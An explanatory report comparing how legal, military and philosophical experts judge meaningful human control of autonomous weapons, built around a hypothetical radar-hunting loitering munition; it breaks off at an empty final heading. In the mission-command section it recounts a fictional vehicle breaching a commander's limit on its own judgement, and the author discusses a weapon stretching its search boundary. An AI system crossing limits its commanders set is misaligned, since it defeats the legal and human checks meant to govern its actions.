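# How experts from different disciplines judge human control of autonomous weapons

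## What are experts judging when they judge human control of a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use several kinds and are developing others. Lawyers, military officers, philosophers, engineers and researchers who study how people work with machines have all written about human control of these weapons, and nearly all want people to keep it. They disagree about what control consists of and how to tell whether people have it. Governments have not settled the matter either. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument that may or may not be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

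### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on what a weapon does. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) lists existing types. Air defence systems such as the Phalanx gun and Iron Dome shoot down incoming missiles and rockets, and smaller systems on armoured vehicles do the same against anti-tank weapons. A robotic sentry watches the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea. Some guided missiles find targets that the attacking aircraft cannot see, and loitering munitions fly over an assigned area until they detect something to dive onto. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) points out that some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. A remotely piloted drone, however, falls outside the definition if its crew makes every targeting decision.

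The worry about control comes from a gap between the person's decision and the weapon's attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". That describes some weapons much better than others. When a ship's gun fires only at incoming missiles, with a crew watching and few civilians nearby, there is rather little uncertainty about what it will strike, when and where, and Amoroso and Tamburrini regard such systems as hardly problematic. Knowing that a weapon is autonomous is therefore not enough to judge whether it is under control.

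### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand describes the human role in relation to a loop, the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop (some authors write "off the loop"), nobody is involved after activation.

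Many specialists find these phrases too crude, partly because each one covers too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can abort.
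5. A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people fixed at planning or activation.

"In the loop" applies equally well to the top three lines, but weighing several possible targets is a different task from approving one.

The phrases also give a person's position but not what the person can do from it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, notes that time pressure and complexity may make oversight more formal than meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly argue that faster weapons could reduce the supervisor to watching choices made at superhuman speed, and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, gets worse when a person's only power is to overrule the machine.

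The loop phrases can quickly describe who acts when, but they are a poor measure of control. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend their user's will from systems onto which the user offloads it, and argues that an off-the-loop weapon of the first kind remains under meaningful control. If that is right, a person inside the loop may control very little and a person outside it a good deal. The label "fully autonomous" can also mislead. Enemark told the UK Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that people sometimes defend a weapon by saying it is not fully autonomous, although automating only some of its functions may already have reduced human control to a morally unacceptable level. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, wants a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exert control, because she thinks workable policy depends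 on one.

### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control", which most of the debate now uses, began as a criticism of British policy. In early 2013 the UK government assured parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, its Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, compared the two statements. People will set some parameters for any weapon's mission, even a fully autonomous one, so a promise of "human control" does not rule out any weapon. Article 36 asked instead for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack.

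The paper set three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system has proposed a particular object as a target. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must be accountable for the consequences. According to the paper, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each needed timely thought about target and context.

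"Attack" is a term of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which imposes three duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care, and all feasible steps, to spare civilians.

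Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, developed the idea in more detail. Heather Roff was then a researcher in politics and international relations at Oxford, Richard Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36, and they wrote for diplomats meeting in Geneva. They started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They then described what control over a technology requires in general. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the setting. Someone must act in time, and a person,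 or another system where events move too fast for people, must be able to intervene in time afterwards. Someone must also be accountable.

Roff and Moyes then assign these elements to different stages. Before a conflict, control lies in design, development, purchasing and training. During an attack, it lies with a commander, who weighs what she expects the weapon to do in a specific place against the risk of unwanted results. A wider area, a longer running time or a more crowded setting makes that prediction harder. After the attack, control means holding people responsible. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) covers similar stages, from before development to review after use, and lists twelve concerns across them.

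Roff and Moyes rest most of their argument on the middle layer. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires precautions from those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that people must exercise judgement over each attack. An order from high command covering a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next unless a human ordered it. They concede that the law does not limit how far apart the targets in a single attack may be or how long it may last, so a broad reading of "attack" would let one human decision cover much more.

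Roff later complained that much of the debate took meaningful human control to mean physical control of the weapon, with a finger on the trigger for every shot or a button for every engagement. She made the complaint in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay she wrote for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) in the week after a 2024 conference in Vienna. She and Moyes had meant a set of processes and rules that people create and enforce. She argued that nobody has ever had physical control of a weapon after releasing it, whether it was a sling or a nuclear missile, and that insisting on physical control could even lead an army to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system that would do less harm. She called "the loop" an unhelpful construct for the same reason.

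Her complaint is fair as applied to the 2016 paper. The 2013 text supports the other reading slightly more than she allows, since it calls for a positive action by an operator to start an attack, though not for each shot. The comparison with older weapons also leaves out the delay between a person's action and the weapon's effect. A stone from a sling lands within seconds, in surroundings the slinger has just seen. With some autonomous weapons, the delay is long enough for the surroundings to change.

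### A weapon that nobody can recall

An anti-radar loitering munition shows how that interval matters. It is a small drone with sensors and a warhead that a crew can launch from a truck. Before launch, the operator enters the target's radar signature, the signal pattern the weapon will use to recognise it. The munition then flies over an area for up to two hours, scanning for that signal. When it detects a match, it dives onto the source and explodes. It has no communication link after take-off, so nobody can redirect or recall it. The case comes from an interview study in which twelve experts compared eight systems.

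| | What the operator knows at launch | What the operator does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The signature that the weapon will match | Which radar will transmit it, or whether any will |
| Place | The area of the search | The point where the weapon will strike |
| Time | The search lasts two hours at most | The moment of the attack |
| Surroundings | Whatever reconnaissance reported beforehand | Who and what will be near the radar when the weapon dives |
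| Intervention | Nobody can stop the weapon | Whether something will happen that would have led the operator to stop it |

Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the same problem with a real loitering munition, the Harpy NG, which can patrol a set area for several hours. Civilians may enter the area during that time, or an enemy may deliberately do something unexpected, so that the conditions that justified the launch no longer hold.

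It can be unclear whether this munition is an autonomous weapon at all. In September 2026 the chair of the Geneva expert group recorded, according to a UN transcript, that a weapon still falls under the group's working definition if people set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The same does not hold for a group of targets that the attackers have themselves identified, such as one particular formation. The munition's classification therefore depends heavily on whether every radar of a certain model shares the signature, in which case the munition selects the target, or it belongs to one known radar, which the operator has arguably already selected. Ireland's delegate had warned earlier in the same round of talks, in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that an exemption for such cases would open a loophole,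 because the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates.

### Five questions and three kinds of disagreement

Put the munition in front of five specialists and each is likely to start somewhere else:

- A lawyer asks whether the people who decide on this attack can make the judgements that the law demands of them.
- A military officer asks who authorised the launch, within what limits, and whether the weapon will carry out the commander's intention.
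- A philosopher asks whether the weapon's behaviour answers to human reasons, and whether some person can rightly answer for it.
- An engineer or AI researcher asks whether the system stays within limits that someone can specify and test.
- A human-factors researcher, who studies how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, asks whether this operator, with this display and this much time, can understand what is going on.

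A field's framing is the question its members ask first, and it largely determines what they will accept as evidence. Experts do not divide neatly by field, though. For example, Amoroso works in a law department and Tamburrini in a department of electrical engineering, and they wrote their review together.

When two experts disagree about the munition, they may only be using different words. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment" to "meaningful human control". In the CERL essay, Roff recalls telling diplomats in 2016 that the two phrases amount to the same thing once one looks at what the law requires. If she is right, an American official and a campaigner could disagree over the phrase and still judge every weapon the same way. Experts also use the same word to mean different things, which is harder to spot. For example, two people may both say "control" when one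 means a body of rules and the other means direct manual operation.

More fundamentally, experts who accept the same definition of meaningful human control may still look for different evidence of it. The lawyer may want to know what the commander knew about the search area, the engineer how often the sensor locks onto the wrong signal, and the human-factors researcher how operators perform when they enter signatures in a hurry. The munition could do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the three specialists could reach different judgments without any of them making a mistake.

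Experts can also share vocabulary and evidence and still reach opposite verdicts, because one will accept a weapon operating for two hours without recall over empty desert or sea and the other will not accept it anywhere. Roff and Moyes expected this. They offered their elements as working tools and held that deciding where to draw the line would be political and not purely technical. A shared glossary would help the official and the campaigner, but it would not settle a disagreement between two people who already understand each other and tolerate different amounts of risk.

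## What do lawyers and military officers look for?

Lawyers and military officers both look for human control mainly in the planning of an attack, and less in the moment when somebody presses a button. The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks, so lawyers ask whether those people could foresee the weapon's effects and keep them within limits. Officers reach a similar view from practice. In an ordinary planned air strike, headquarters staff choose the target, estimate the civilian harm and recommend the weapon before the pilot takes off.

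On this view, the loitering munition that searches for a radar signal for up to two hours can be under human control even though nobody can recall it. Whether it is depends on what its crew and their commanders knew and decided before the launch.

### The duties of Article 57

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, on which Roff and Moyes built their argument, requires several precautions of the people who plan or decide on an attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper dated December 2025, explains that these duties fall on people because states and armed groups are abstract entities, so only human beings can apply the rules on their behalf. A machine can carry out a technical task such as matching a signal, but a person must still determine whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's process is good enough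 for this particular attack, and remains accountable for those judgments.

Besides the general duty of constant care, the article contains more specific duties, and each of them raises a practical question about the munition:

| Duty under Article 57 | What the crew and their commanders have to settle |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | Whether anything except an enemy military radar could send out a matching signal in the search area |
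| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Whether another weapon, a smaller area or a shorter search would endanger fewer people |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | Who may be near any radar that the weapon could find, and what its destruction would gain |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm excessive | What can take the place of a recall |
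| Warn civilians in advance, unless circumstances do not permit it | Whether a useful warning is possible when nobody knows where the weapon will strike |
| Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | Whether to accept a weapon that dives onto the first match it detects |

"Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The duties therefore require planners to seek the information they can reasonably get, but not to be certain.

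Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and about whether several strikes by one weapon count as one attack or many. In the ICRC's view, each time the weapon selects and engages a target is a separate attack, and each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. No human assessment is possible after activation, so it has to happen beforehand. Similarly, several treaty rules on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. Roff and Moyes conceded that a broad notion of "attack" would let one human decision cover a great deal, and the ICRC's reading partly resolves this difficulty. A commander may still cover many strikes with one decision, but must judge in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. That judgement has to allow for changes the commander could reasonably foresee.

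That task is easier with a weapon that attacks military radars than with most others. Under the law, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A military radar usually qualifies by nature, and will probably still qualify in two hours. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops qualifies only while it does so, and a sensor may not be able to tell it from a similar lorry carrying fleeing families.

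Proportionality is harder to judge, because the expected harm depends on who is near a radar whose position may still be unknown. The ICRC allows some latitude in assessing military advantage, and gives the example of loitering weapons that hunt radars. If they are part of a larger air attack on an enemy's air defences, the commander may weigh the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, provided that the attack is a finite event with defined limits.

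The crew still has a duty to cancel the attack, even without a communication link to the munition. The ICRC holds that the rules on precautions may require the commander to choose a different weapon if it would let someone intervene in time and using it is feasible. Planners therefore need to consider the missing link before launch.

### The weapons review of Article 36

Some of the legal work comes long before an attack. Article 36 of the same protocol, from which the campaigning organisation takes its name, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, while the commander has to judge one attack. A weapon that has passed its review can still be used in an unlawful attack. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon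 that recognises a type of troop carrier. Activating it where civilian vehicles can be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon itself is lawful.

A weapon fails legal review outright if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Reviewers of the munition would want to know how precisely its sensor recognises a target's signature and how accurately it dives, and engineers' reliability tests would supply much of the evidence. The reviewers could then approve it with restrictions, such as using it only in areas where few other transmitters operate.

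Weapons that learn are harder to review. If the software keeps changing after the review, the weapon used in an attack is not exactly the one the reviewer examined. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a change affects how the system selects or engages targets. It also says that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing".

### Kwik's five elements

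Articles 36 and 57 do not mention human control. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022), a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, tried to connect the phrase to what a commander does. He collected claims made between 2013 and 2021 by states, international organisations, campaigners and scholars about what meaningful human control requires. He first sorted them into six categories from an earlier Swedish study, then merged and divided these into five elements. His central claim is that lists of requirements that seem to conflict fit together when they follow the order in which a commander makes decisions. His scheme centres on the "Deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon.

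First, the Deployer needs *awareness*, which means understanding the weapon, the place where it will operate and how each will affect the other. For the munition, they need recent reconnaissance of the search area and must know how well the sensor distinguishes between radar models. They must also know what the weapon does if the enemy switches the radar off halfway through the dive or sets up a decoy transmitter. Kwik expressly includes enemy countermeasures because attackers must consider foreseeable ones that might endanger civilians.

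*Weaponeering* is the military term for choosing the means to achieve a desired effect on a target. Kwik considers it the most powerful form of control over any weapon, because the Deployer can choose not to use the weapon. For example, a crew with a two-day-old picture of a busy area can leave the munition on its truck.

*Context control* covers the limits that the Deployer imposes after choosing the weapon. These include settings such as the signature, restrictions on area and time, and changes to the surroundings, such as closing a road to civilian traffic. Kwik also places a live link between weapon and operator under this heading. He looked for common ground in the literature but found none on this point, because some authors insist that people must take part in real time and others expressly deny that the law requires it. He kept the link in the scheme and marked it as disputed. The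 munition's lack of a link is its most controversial feature, and the scheme gives readers the least help in judging it.

*Prediction* results from awareness and context control together. A commander who understands a weapon poorly can partly make up for it by confining the weapon more tightly. The munition's crew cannot predict which radar it will hit, but they can predict that, if it works properly, it will either hit a source with the specified signature, in the specified area, within two hours, or hit nothing. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, this can be enough if every possible strike would be lawful, but it will not satisfy someone who wants the crew to foresee the actual strike.

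In Kwik's view, the last element, *accountability*, follows from the others. Holding someone responsible generally requires a mental element, such as knowledge or intent, and a causal connection. Deployers gain the knowledge through awareness and prediction, and they create the causal connection by choosing the weapon and the limits on its use. A Deployer who knew that the area was crowded and launched anyway would therefore struggle to shift responsibility to the weapon.

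Kwik's argument works against careless Deployers, but Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, had already described a case it does not cover. A trained and well-informed operator, who has done everything Kwik asks, deploys a well-tested weapon, and it does something that amounts to a serious violation of the law. In Crootof's view, nobody is liable under international criminal law because nobody acted wilfully, even though everyone can see who was supposedly in control. She proposes a system of "war torts", under which states would be responsible for such violations and have to compensate the victims. Philosophers treat this gap in liability as a moral problem as well as a legal one.

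### Is the existing law enough?

Most of these lawyers would accept the questions in the Article 57 table. They disagree about whether states need to agree on further rules, and much of that disagreement comes from different views of how software affects human decisions.

In *Autonomous weapons and human control* (2018), a post on a blog that the ICRC hosts but whose contents are not its official views, Tim McFarland argues that the software in an autonomous weapon carries out a decision process defined by the people who wrote it. A commander who uses such a weapon is therefore choosing between a human decision made during the attack and a human decision specified earlier and executed by a machine. In his view, meaningful human control means using whatever human or technical measures keep the operation within the commander's intent and the law, which may or may not include a person in or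 on the loop. McFarland acknowledges other reasons for wanting a person involved, such as the dignity of those whom the weapon attacks, but thinks that a rule based on them should be justified separately and not presented as a rule about control.

A reader objected that programmers cannot control what a machine will learn later. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict in advance what it could learn. He left open whether they must foresee every change in the machine's behaviour or only guarantee that it stays within acceptable limits.

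Crootof supports the existing law more hesitantly. She does not reject meaningful human control, and she sees a use in its vagueness, because states often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. But the term could mean that a person approves every action, that a person can veto actions, or that the original programming is enough. She therefore wants the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to set a minimum, so that no definition of control can weaken the protection they already give.

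Crootof is warning against definitions like the one proposed in 2014 by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group opposed to autonomous weapons. It required a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Hardly any projectile weapon since the catapult would meet that definition. Crootof gives the example of a commander who can use either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. A rule that ranked control above everything else would favour the bomber because it keeps a person closer to the target, even though the guided munition will often put both the attacking side and nearby civilians at less risk.

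The ICRC agrees with McFarland that a human always makes the decision to launch. It objects that this decision leaves too much unknown, because the facts that determine whether a strike is lawful may arise only after the programmer and the commander have finished their work. A soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands becomes a protected person within seconds, but to a sensor he may look much like a soldier who is about to shoulder a weapon. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states take it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Human Rights Watch (2020) adds that the states that negotiated the additional protocols could not have envisioned full autonomy and wrote rules for humans to apply.

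On this basis the ICRC proposes two prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and one on those that target people. For all others it wants limits on:

- the type of target, which would have to be a military objective by nature
- the duration, area and number of strikes
- the situation, which would exclude places where civilians or civilian objects are present.

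It would also require human supervision and the ability to intervene as far as feasible, and self-destruction or self-neutralisation where these are not feasible. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC also warned that weapons which target people could spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

A lawyer who agrees with McFarland can reply that the law already forbids an attack this risky. The ICRC largely accepts the point, saying that a rigorous weapons review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But states interpret the existing rules differently, so the ICRC wants them to agree on a common text. Its main precedent is landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and restricted further in 1996. In 1997 most states decided that these limits were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether. States banned blinding lasers before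 anyone had used them on a battlefield, and the ICRC considers this the better model.

Crootof's objection is somewhat weaker against these proposals, because they would add to existing law without replacing any of it and do not require a live link in every case. But part of the objection still applies, because an army barred from using an autonomous weapon anywhere near civilians might use a less accurate weapon there instead.

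In practice, the two sides may differ little over the munition. It attacks radars, not people, within a set area and for at most two hours, so it could fit the ICRC's proposed rules if a live link was not feasible and the weapon disabled itself after an unsuccessful search. Both sides could approve a launch over empty desert. If the search area included a few farmhouses, a lawyer who relies on existing law would weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and might approve the launch, while the proposed treaty would prohibit it regardless of that balance.

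### Control spread across many people

Officers complain that this debate concentrates on a person with a weapon and overlooks the organisation around them. Merel Ekelhof's *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) makes this case by describing a strike that involves no autonomous weapon. It draws on a larger project in which she interviewed or talked with more than 50 people who work in targeting, and observed exercises and war games.

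An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended type and number of weapons, the intended points of impact and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot then goes through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding the target here means flying within range of it. The pilot does not identify the compound by eye, because clouds hide it. Tracking it takes little effort because it is a building. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis.

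Ekelhof thinks one can argue either way about whether this pilot exercises meaningful human control, and that it may be the wrong question. Many people control the strike by making different decisions at different times, which she calls "distributed control". She thinks a better question is whether the military organisation as a whole can ensure control over its critical decisions. Like Crootof, she worries about badly designed rules. Regulation based on a misunderstanding of how armies choose targets could weaken existing law.

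Ekelhof's example is a strong argument against judging control by the person who releases the weapon, but it supports autonomous weapons less than it may appear to. Nobody in the cockpit saw the compound, but somebody at headquarters had identified it and examined its location. With the autonomous munition, the staff may have examined only a target signature and an area. Ekelhof also describes missions in which the pilot starts with little more than an area to patrol and receives targets during the flight. These missions are closer to the munition's in time and place, but a person still decides on the strike after the target has appeared. Under distributed control, twenty people can share the knowledge needed for an attack, but each piece of that knowledge still has to come from one of them.

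### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy also emphasises human judgement rather than steering. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, training and doctrine to support this. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the department first issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. A Department of Defense summary adds that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement.

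The directive neither defines a minimum amount of judgement nor requires a person in the loop. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Like Roff, the article objects to the language of the loop, and it treats the decision to authorise force, made before deployment, as the decisive judgement. On this view, a commander who studies the area, sets the limits and authorises the munition's launch may have exercised an appropriate level of judgement, even though nobody can intervene afterwards. The word "appropriate" sensibly allows the required judgement to differ between a ship's defensive gun and a weapon over a city, but its weakness is that it also lets the department decide how much is enough.

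*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In the same month, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A U.S. Senate bill (2026) with the same requirement would also make it policy to provide "continuous and rigorous human oversight". A munition without a communications link could not comply if Congress meant continuous oversight of each weapon in flight, but it might if Congress meant oversight of the whole operation.

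Military doctrine has meanwhile moved towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes new targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing them. The principles describe future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, and state that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is the Pentagon's account of its current practice, and it goes further than the 2023 directive requires.

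### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), writing from Australia, propose dropping the word "control" altogether. Their model is mission command, an approach with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army that NATO and many Western forces have adopted. The commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired end state and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the mission. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to direct capable machines in a similar way. They argue that constant supervision wastes an autonomous system's speed and depends on communication links that an enemy will try to jam.

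They assess whether a machine can meet six principles of mission command. They judge that it can act on a commander's intent, follow mission orders and accept risk. It can also show understanding in a functional sense and take initiative within limits. They judge that it cannot meet the principle of mutual trust, because it cannot trust the commander, even if the commander has confidence in it.

Their worked example is a fictional rescue. A commander asks an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly covered one and tells it to put concealment before speed. It must report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour because the soldier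 could die if it waited. The commander approves afterwards, and the authors present the episode as the disciplined initiative one would hope for from a good subordinate.

Delegation to a human subordinate rests on more than competence. A lieutenant can ask what an order means, object to it, and refuse it if it is clearly unlawful, and a court can punish her if she abuses her discretion. The vehicle can query an order only in the narrow sense that it confirms its orders and requests guidance when it reaches a limit the commander has set. It cannot recognise that the order itself is wrong unless somebody has anticipated the problem, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Delegating to a machine instead of a lieutenant therefore leaves one person at that point in the chain, rather than two, who can answer for what follows.

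Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always precedes the deployment of a machine, and that a military unit as a whole can ensure accountability through its established rules and doctrine. That may work well for finding out what went wrong and correcting it, but it does not identify the person who should answer for an unlawful strike. The natural candidate is the commander, who is now responsible for the choices left to the machine as well as for the order. "Command" therefore leads back to Kwik's Deployer and to Article 57, except that the Deployer has handed over more of the choices.

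The example also avoids the hardest case, because the vehicle attacks nobody. A detour that breaks a 5% limit to save a life is easy to forgive. Suppose a weapon has orders to stay inside a search area, loses contact, and decides that the commander's purpose justifies going 7% beyond the boundary. The commander judged the lawfulness of strikes inside that boundary, and nobody has checked who lives outside it. In an attack, some limits are part of the legal assessment itself, so a machine that may relax them undermines that assessment. The proposal does call for certified bounds on a machine's behaviour, but it would be much safer if it separated limits the machine may trade off from limits it may never cross.

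A deeper conflict with the ICRC's position concerns prediction. The ICRC wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty. Hepworth and colleagues think predicting everything a machine will do may be impossible, and instead aim to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences. The two approaches can be reconciled only if the constraints are firm enough that every action they allow would be lawful.

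Mission command also needs a machine that can interpret a purpose and plan how to achieve it, and Hepworth and colleagues list greater autonomy among their requirements. The anti-radar munition can do neither. It compares signals with the signature in its memory, so its commander has to control it by choosing the signature, search area and time limit, and by deciding whether to launch it.

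## What do philosophers look for?

Philosophers usually ask first what human control is supposed to achieve, whereas lawyers begin with duties that states have already accepted, and officers with the way an army plans its attacks. In 2023 Davidovic listed five purposes that people commonly have in mind when they call for human control.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, a person belongs wherever tests show that a person reduces mistakes. For a ship's gun facing fast missiles, that could mean having no one in the firing sequence. If the purpose is responsibility, an institution has more freedom about where to put the person, and could even assign the role arbitrarily as long as the assignment is clear. Dignity is stricter, because most accounts of it require a human to take the last step before the killing. Democratic consent requires that the people a system affects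 understand it well enough to challenge it. Institutional stability may need only the appearance of control, as when a company keeps a back-up driver in a self-driving car to reassure pedestrians.

These purposes can conflict. Suppose an army adds a radio link to the radar munition so that an operator must approve each dive. The change may satisfy someone who cares about dignity, but it could make the weapon less safe if the enemy can easily jam or exploit the link. Davidovic's list does not rank the purposes, and much of the philosophical disagreement about weapons is about how to rank them.

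### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers of technology at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, gave a widely cited account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They took their idea of control from the debate about free will, where philosophers ask when people control their own actions well enough to deserve praise or blame. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza answer that a person needs "guidance control", which means that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees a strong reason to go out and help a stranger, but cannot do it, does not respond to reasons in the right way. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but still lacks guidance control, because the process belongs to someone else.

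Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the process by which people act, so that a person can in principle keep control while a machine carries out some of the steps. They turn the two parts of guidance control into two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the effects.
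- *Tracing.* At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be able to, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It requires a system to behave correctly in the actual circumstances and also if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. It scored well because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracing can be illustrated by a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is still responsible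 because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

The radar munition on its own tracks its commander's reasons poorly. The commander wants to destroy enemy radars and spare civilians. The munition responds to the radar signature, which serves the first aim, but to nothing that would help it spare civilians. If the enemy drives a mobile radar into a school yard an hour after launch, the commander has a strong new reason not to attack, but the munition still dives at the radar.

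But the conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, machine, rules and surroundings, and designers can improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under control on a road that cyclists cannot enter. Suppose the crew launches the munition over open sea where reconnaissance has found only warships. No civilian vessel transmits the signature it targets, and its search area stops well short of any port. The munition then does what the commander's reasons require in every situation that could realistically arise in two hours. Tracing holds if she has trained with the weapon, knows how its sensor fails and accepts responsibility for its strikes. The arrangement then meets both conditions, even though nobody watches the munition or could stop it.

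Tracing is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because one person must understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in this case has meaningful control, even though everyone has acted in good faith. The two philosophers therefore doubt that existing targeting procedures will be enough for future weapons. *Meaningful human control* (2021) treats the two conditions as high-level design requirements, which engineers must still translate into system properties before they can apply the account.

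Oddly, the account implies that an indiscriminate weapon is under meaningful human control when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what she is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they think control is necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which reworks the two conditions for AI agents, describes a stricter view: a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not merely to whatever motivates them. On that view, the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition.

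### The responsibility gap

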